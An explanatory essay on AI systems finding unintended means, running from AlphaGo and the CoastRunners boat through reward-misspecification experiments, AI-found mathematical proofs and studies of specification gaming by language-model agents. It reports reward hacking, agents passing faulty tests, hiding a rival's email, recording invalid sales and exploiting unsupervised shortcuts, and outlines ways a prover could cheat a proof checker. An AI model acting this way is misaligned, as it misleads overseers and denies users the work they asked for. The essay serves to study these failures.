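In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, trained the neural networks of its Go program AlphaGo on 30 million moves by human experts. According to Google's blog post *AlphaGo*, the networks could then predict the next human move 57% of the time. They then improved through reinforcement learning by playing thousands of games against each other. One network proposes moves, another predicts who will win, and the program searches ahead through possible moves.

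In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. According to Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, said the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 in a statement reprinted by History of Information. Fan Hui says that figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

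With 36 stones on the board, Lee could have considered each of the roughly 325 empty points, but not every plan that might follow, because the game has 10^170 possible board configurations, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. A move's strength depends on what follows it, so a player can know that a move is legal without suspecting that it is strong. Move 37 looks like a method that professionals had dismissed, since they all knew the point was available and had learned not to play there.

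Move 37 was unusual for a person, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't show that a human couldn't have found it. The figure applies to one particular move. If 200 of the 325 legal moves each had that probability, a human would play one of them about once in fifty moves. Two games later, Lee played a move with the same estimated odds, move 78, which helped him win that game.

DeepMind had no reason to regret AlphaGo's surprising play, because it wanted only to win and AlphaGo, like a chess program, could only choose moves.

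### The boat that went in circles

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a less welcome surprise, from an agent that the AI laboratory OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect success in the race and had included the game in its internal tests for racing agents.

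The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than human players' and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. In Arbital's terms, circling scored high on U, the points OpenAI had rewarded, and low on V, the racing OpenAI had intended.

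Anyone who wanted only points could have found the lagoon and understood at once why it scored well. The strategy was a new combination, and OpenAI's staff probably missed it because they were thinking about a race.

Google DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". Ignoring any discount for later rewards, this means the agent receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from situation s to s′, where Φ(s) is a number attached to each situation, such as the distance a boat has covered along the course. These differences add up to zero on any path that returns to its starting point, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. In CoastRunners, the agent could gain by circling because the targets gave the reward again on every lap.

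OpenAI suggested, among other remedies, having the agent imitate people. Nearly all people try to finish the race, so this would have kept the boat out of the lagoon. The same approach would almost certainly have kept AlphaGo from playing move 37, its best-known move, which a program that only imitated expert players would have played about once in 10,000 tries.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. An agent can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so that only its own team can unlock it.

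A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10. The agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents played against opponents that were learning at the same time, so each improvement by one team gave the other a new problem to solve. Six strategies appeared in turn:

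| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort by a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
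| Locking all the boxes too | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had believed that locking the ramps would be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But seekers can still climb a locked ramp. A seeker drags a box next to the ramp, walks up the ramp onto the box, and grabs the box. In this simulator an agent can push itself along even when it is not on the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. The seeker rides the box to the fort and jumps in.

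Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building, but not box surfing. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Yet the team had written the rules for moving and grabbing, so box surfing was a new combination of rules already in its code. It would not work outside the simulation, because a person standing on a crate can't glide across a room by holding on to it.

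Packt Hub lists other faults the agents found in the simulated physics. Some hiders removed the ramps by exploiting how objects collide. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

In one variant the seekers' only goal was to eat food pellets, and the hiders' was to stop them. Baker and colleagues hoped to see large forts around the food. Instead the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes, a result they call completely surprising. The hiders were already penalized for going near the outer walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers applied that penalty throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to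 push the seekers into the corner. The hiders needed twice as much experience to learn this, but they still trapped the seekers. This is close to Arbital's story of the nearest unblocked strategy, although the penalty was meant to keep the hiders near the food.

Such discoveries depended heavily on the conditions. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four of the six stages appeared, and when they also reduced each team to one agent, only two did. Agents trained on small batches of experience never reached ramp defence. With the standard settings, the timed runs took 34 hours and 132.3 million games to reach that stage. Baker and colleagues thought this environment was unlikely to yield a seventh strategy.

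The skills the agents learned in hide-and-seek did not transfer well. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and the agents did slightly better than the comparison agents on three of them. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though building shelters had been central to the hundreds of millions of games they had already played.

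### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic test of whether surprises become more common as agents become more capable, which a single surprising agent cannot show. They trained agents of varying capability on a *proxy* reward, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, then scored the agents' behaviour by a "true" reward not used in training.

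Pan and colleagues tested agents in four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controls some of the cars. In an epidemic simulator based on Austin, Texas, it tightens or relaxes social distancing each day. In the other two, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for the intended goals in these environments. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, and others replaced one measure with another that sounds equivalent. One covered only part of the road, just as a city can push congestion onto local streets by monitoring speeds only on its highways.

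Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, across two to four orders of magnitude. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions, or the quality of its observations.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
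| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
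| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case involves a car joining a highway from a slip road. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

An example with invented numbers shows why that raises the average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second, and a merging car travelling at 20 slows them to 27. The average over all eleven cars is 26.4. If the merging car stops instead and the others stay at 30, the average is 27.3, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

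The count of five declines in nine depends partly on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, and average intensive-care use and the average level of restriction both stayed low. Pan and colleagues count this seemingly excellent result as a decline because their true reward includes the political harm of imposing restrictions before the public sees any sign of illness. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true reward fell because the treatment cost more. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would gladly choose the more expensive treatment.

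Whether true reward falls also depends on how capability is measured. The table shows no decline in true reward for the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that kind of proxy for longer, its true reward rose at first and later fell.

The researchers designed all nine flaws, so they may have anticipated some of the results, but one exploit was certainly unplanned. They rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks mostly flew better, which raised both this reward and the true score. But some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so the plane survived without flying anywhere.

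The abrupt changes are the most worrying result for anyone who tests a weak system to learn about a stronger one. Agents just below the threshold behaved acceptably, and their scores gave little warning. Checking the proxy against the true reward on ordinary behaviour didn't help much either. In most cases the two rose and fell together even in agents that went wrong, so a proxy can look sound on every plan its designers examine. (Theorems on proxies address when this happens.)

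Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. They measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen bad agent more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. One detector scored 88.9% in one traffic setting but 45.2% in the epidemic task, and every detector they list fell below 60% on at least one task.

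The experiment is good evidence that a more capable optimiser can serve its designers' aims less well, and that the change can be sudden. It is much weaker evidence about general planners, because Pan and colleagues trained each agent for one environment, with actions such as accelerating or giving insulin, and no agent could bring in knowledge from elsewhere. The larger networks also did not always find a new means. Stopping the car raises average speed by a different mechanism from merging smoothly, but giving a larger dose of insulin uses the old means more heavily. The researchers picked the nine proxies because they were flawed, so we can't infer from the results how often an ordinary reward goes wrong.

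### Later tests of the same question

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposed letting an agent pursue the proxy while keeping its behaviour close to a reference. He reports that this worked better than existing methods in realistic simulations. As with imitation, the drawback is that the agent has less freedom to try good means far from the reference.

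Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a version of the boat race. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. Some of the puzzles have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In the boat race puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction.

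Without any training on the puzzle, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off it. It averaged 9.43 in visible reward and 12.66 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran laps as intended and averaged 24.07 in visible reward and 48.42 on the hidden score. In CoastRunners the agent had circled because circling scored more than racing, whereas GPT-5-mini's loop earned less than running laps even in visible reward.

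One could object that the models were not told the puzzle's goal, which Çağatan and Zhao left out to keep them from reciting safe behaviour they had read about. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of 48.42. They take this to suggest that the missing goal was not the main problem. But a gain of 31 points is large, and without the goal this model had averaged −19.94 in visible reward, so it was failing at the puzzle rather than exploiting it.

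Behaviour that looked good could also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking moved directly onto the tile that could switch it off and got a high hidden score. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Before training, all of them did badly on both scores. After training, models of every size settled into the back-and-forth loop in the boat race, and the two largest earned about 22 in visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to too little exploration. In their account, the models could read the grid well enough to find a nearby reward immediately, training reinforced what they had found, and they never tried a full lap. If they are right,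 the unintended behaviour came from searching too little, which is nearly the opposite of a capable planner finding an option its designers overlooked.

In a puzzle where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, larger models earned higher hidden scores, unlike in the five cases where Pan and colleagues recorded declines. The score stayed near zero for the smallest models, reached about 10 in two of three runs with 7 billion parameters, and reached about 25 with 14 billion, in runs that Çağatan and Zhao had to stop early for lack of money. The largest model still took the shortcut, and its visible reward was about 40.

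Several repairs tried on smaller models, including feedback on individual steps, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for varied output, all failed to remove the problem. Prompting the model to question the obvious move made it explore more at first, but it went back to using the shortcut once it came across it.

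## New algorithms and proofs found by AI systems, 2022–2026

The racing boat disappointed OpenAI because the points it earned were a poor measure of racing. Mathematicians, by contrast, can often state exactly what they want, so they can leave the method open. Someone who wants a conjecture settled will accept a proof that uses geometry, number theory or an entirely new method.

### Checking the end whatever the route

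Many of these searches use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps, then accepts or rejects the proof. In Arbital's terms, U is the kernel's acceptance and V is a correct answer to the conjecture, and the two almost coincide.

A formal statement can still differ from the open problem if someone writes the conjecture down wrongly. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician has to confirm that the two match. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a problem about "density", a word with several definitions. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

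A program that only had to get a proof accepted could also do so without any mathematics. It could declare the conjecture an axiom, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or hide code in the proof file that tampers with the verdict. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator, which compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the entire proof through the kernel again, in a place the agent can't reach. Like Ofria's last repair, this tests the outcome, but it is reliable only if the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox around them are sound.

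Looser checks need additional safeguards. HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision, so it also needs a language model to reject answers that simply copy in the number.

### Faster ways to multiply matrices

AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, looked for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

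p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer, and each is also used in another entry. The scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

A scheme of this kind amounts to breaking up a three-dimensional array T, which records which products belong in which entry of the answer:

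T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_r⊗v_r⊗w_r.

Each term stands for one multiplication. The vector *u* gives the combination of entries from the first matrix, *v* gives the combination from the second, and *w* gives where the product goes. The aim is to make *r* as small as possible, and anyone can check a proposed answer by adding up the terms.

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) turned this into a single-player game. The player starts with T and at each move subtracts one term, made from three vectors of whole numbers from −2 to 2. The player loses a point for each move, and the game ends when only zeros are left. For 4 × 4 matrices, the three vectors have 48 entries in total, which gives 5^48, or about 4 × 10^33, choices at each move. AlphaTensor learned to play with a neural network and a tree search, much as AlphaGo had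 learned Go.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes an evolutionary algorithm that searches through computer programs. Language models read a program and its score and propose an edit. An evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the better programs supply the material for later edits. The algorithm is like Thompson's, except that the changes come from a model trained on a great deal of code. In the matrix work, the program being edited was itself a search for good values of u, v and w.

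| Matrices | Earlier record | New result | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4, arithmetic modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5, arithmetic modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 80 | 76 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4, complex numbers | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 | AlphaEvolve |
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 | Both |

People soon improved on some of these results. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its 96-step scheme to 95 steps. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, two fewer than the 48-multiplication scheme, but it relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*. This is generally false for matrices, so unlike Strassen's method, Waksman's can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix.

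Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 well-studied mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, so in most cases it found nothing better than what people already had. The researchers chose the problems themselves, but these figures are still closer to a rate than most evidence on the strong thesis.

### The unit distance conjecture

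In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. On a large grid with spacing 1, most points have twelve others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so bigger grids do better, but the gain is slow. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), and the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

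On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof, with comments from each of its nine authors. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of larger number systems, each of which forms a grid in more dimensions, and projected points from those grids onto the plane. The method needs number systems that grow without limit while a measure of their complexity stays bounded, and Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to get them. In the paper's worked example, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is enough because any fixed excess over 1 refutes the conjecture.

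Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people had missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other number system and let the set of points grow. Every choice gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying number systems, but he kept their degree (roughly, their number of dimensions) bounded. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but the idea frightened him because it often doesn't work out, so the means that succeeded was close to one he had dismissed. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

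Most of the nine praise the result, but they differ on how new the method is. Their joint introduction traces the crucial ideas to earlier papers, and Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers doubts these three are enough but thinks the full series would be fairly short. He guesses that an expert would need many more hints to find Guth and Katz's proof on a related Erdős problem, which used several surprising ideas.

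Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who studied the model's counterexample could have found it themselves in about the same time, had anyone gathered them and asked. Her claim is plausible, but nobody had gathered such a group in 80 years. Tsimerman adds that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

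### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point in the same space. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, you can reverse the map within a small enough neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture says that another polynomial map then reverses it everywhere.

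On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, whom Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* places at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Writing u for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this in an afternoon. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the next day, confirmed it in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

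Finding the map is much harder than checking it, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so trying maps at random would almost certainly fail.

Tao then rebuilds the example from school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, L₁, L₂ and L₃, it could have come from L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, or L₃ times L₁L₂, so you can't recover the original pair from the product alone. But if you know the pair and the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and you can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor. Once a further condition fixes how the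 two factors are scaled, multiplication is therefore reversible near each point but not overall, as a counterexample must be.

The remaining step is to restrict this map to a slice that polynomials can convert into ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of slice works, but Tao writes that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) derives a counterexample using only very elementary mathematics. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found his example, beyond the use of AI. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes another method, which uses the tangent lines of a curve, and extends it to every dimension above two. The conjecture is still open in two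 dimensions.

### What the announcements leave out

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, pointed out that few of these successes come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom take from the lecture four weaknesses in the evidence: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human help, and overlap with existing literature. They add that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

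In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". On 1 August OpenAI announced that an early version of its model Astra had solved ten open problems. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

Humans also help by choosing the question. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that after OpenAI named its ten problems, people gave one of them to two older models, and both solved it. The older models could apparently find the means to solve the problem but needed someone to direct them to it.

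At worst, a model only repeats a published solution. According to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had actually found published solutions unknown to Bloom, who keeps the public list of these problems. At the other extreme, a model combines known results in a way that counts as real research. Even experts can struggle to tell where a proof falls between the two. Wood observes that the unit distance manuscript failed to cite several closely related papers. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who left them out had not known of them, but a model is in some sense familiar with everything it was trained on.

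A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to tell who found a means. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, people had already told Claude part of the discovery. Testing whether the enzymes work would not show who made the discovery, just as checking a proof in Lean does not show whose idea it was.

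### Sixty-eight open problems

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these weaknesses. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, picking those he considered the most interesting and difficult. He required that a human solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human guidance and no internet access, though it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

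Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A prerelease version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the experimenters calculated its spending using an older model's prices, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. They excluded a third Astra solution from the corrected score because it had cost $405.

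They also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which don't count towards the score. Including the benchmark run, it solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Question | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can *n* whole numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
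| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if each finite part almost needs only two? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from *n* numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates can occur when a network must avoid a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

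Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Requiring formal proofs makes the test harder, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the ordinary-language version could cite.

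Problem 1 was probably the oldest open problem that Erdős had posed. Every subset of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest of *n* numbers with this property is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can be smaller than any given fraction of 2^n if *n* is large enough.

Problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, says that any network with *n* points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with *k* points. Astra's proof is short. In a network with *n* points and *m* links, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to put all the points in order and then pick a later point linked to the first. Astra showed by induction that if the network lacks some tree with *k* points, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways, so *m* is at most (k − 2)n/2. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard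 technique, but nobody had found the right thing to count for this problem.

Successful attempts at the same problem did not always use the same argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Reading one successful attempt would therefore not have been enough to predict the method of the next, even from the same model.

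*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Mathematicians are still working through them and have not settled how new the methods are. Bloom had fixed his list of 68 problems before the release, so it gives some idea of the rate at which open problems are being solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's papers, which is a quarter of the list in about two months. The count includes anyone's solutions, and spending on them was not limited to $300 per problem.

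### New combinations, so far

Nearly all the methods that experts have understood so far combine known elements in new ways. The matrix schemes consist of additions and multiplications, the unit distance proof uses number theory from the 1960s and later, and the Jacobian counterexample comes from multiplying polynomials. Mathematicians had failed to find these methods for decades but could follow them within days. Tsimerman had already considered the decisive step in the unit distance construction and backed away from it. Some of the newest proofs may turn out to use a different kind of method. Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the hardest of Astra's five, and he expects experts to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

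Mathematics may be unable to provide a full example of an unknown mechanism, because a formal proof includes everything a reader needs to check it. The 11th-century householder could not understand an air conditioner because he lacked facts about the world. The nearest equivalent in mathematics would be a proof that the kernel accepts although no mathematician can understand why it works. People could still rely on the theorem, since they would know exactly what it states and the proof has no side effects. They would have much less reason to trust a plan for a power station that they understood just as poorly.

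These results strongly support the weak thesis, because many come with exact proof that the new means works. They are less informative about the strong thesis, because an open problem has no known solution. Any solution is therefore unlisted, and the success rates show only how often a system finds one. AlphaEvolve's count is more relevant because its problems already had good answers, and the system usually did not improve on them.

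Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that could show whether an AI system can do more than combine known tools. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes his "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover has to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using geometric machinery that other mathematicians had spent many years building. To pass, a system would have to build such machinery itself or find a proof that does not need it.

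## Language-model agents that pass tests by unintended means, 2024–2026

Most people who commission software can't check it as strictly as a proof checker checks a proof. They test the program on a sample of inputs, and it can pass every test without doing what they wanted. An agent that writes software is therefore in much the same position as the racing boat, because its score only roughly measures how well it does the job.

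A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a file editor. The model reads the task and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until it submits its work. Developers also put many of these models through *reasoning training*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out its working before it answers. A program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever working led to answers that passed.

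Researchers use the term *specification gaming* when a system scores well on a stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. They also call this *reward hacking*, especially if the system learned to do it in training. They have published many examples from language models since late 2024, and in 2026 several groups tried to find out how often it happens and why.

### Eight settings with easy shortcuts

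Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Inviting hostile customers to rate the service less often than friendly ones |
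| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to meet a quota |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, scores revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that will earn the most points |
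| Multiple choice, actions | Choosing an undesirable action that earns a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, the gaming rate is the difference between a model's rates in two conditions. For example, a model that fails to invite 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones has a gaming rate of 20%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Some of the instructions may be ambiguous, since an instruction to pass all the tests could reasonably be read to include the faulty one. The researchers accept this possibility but note that in most settings at least one model had a low rate, which they take as a sign that the settings measure something real.

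The study deliberately made gaming easy, so that weak models could do it as well as strong ones. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt states which wrong answer will earn the most points, so the model has nothing to discover. The study therefore measures whether models *use* an unintended means in plain view. It is much weaker evidence on whether they can *find* one that their designers missed. The paper also acknowledges that it may have missed more complex gaming by the strongest models.

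### What reasoning training changed

The most informative part of the study compares four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, the developer made the later model by giving the earlier one reasoning training. The later model gamed more in all four pairs. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, where a 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models, where the earlier one had already learned from reasoning written by other reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 gamed 56% more than V3, the model it came from.

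The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. On those figures, a rate of 10% would become about 40% in coding and 14% elsewhere. All the later models had practised on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, so the large increase in coding is what we would expect if they were repeating habits that training had rewarded. The smaller increase elsewhere is harder to explain that way, because recording sales and answering customers have little in common with programming exercises. (Some of the models had also trained on a broader set of tasks, which may account for part of it.)

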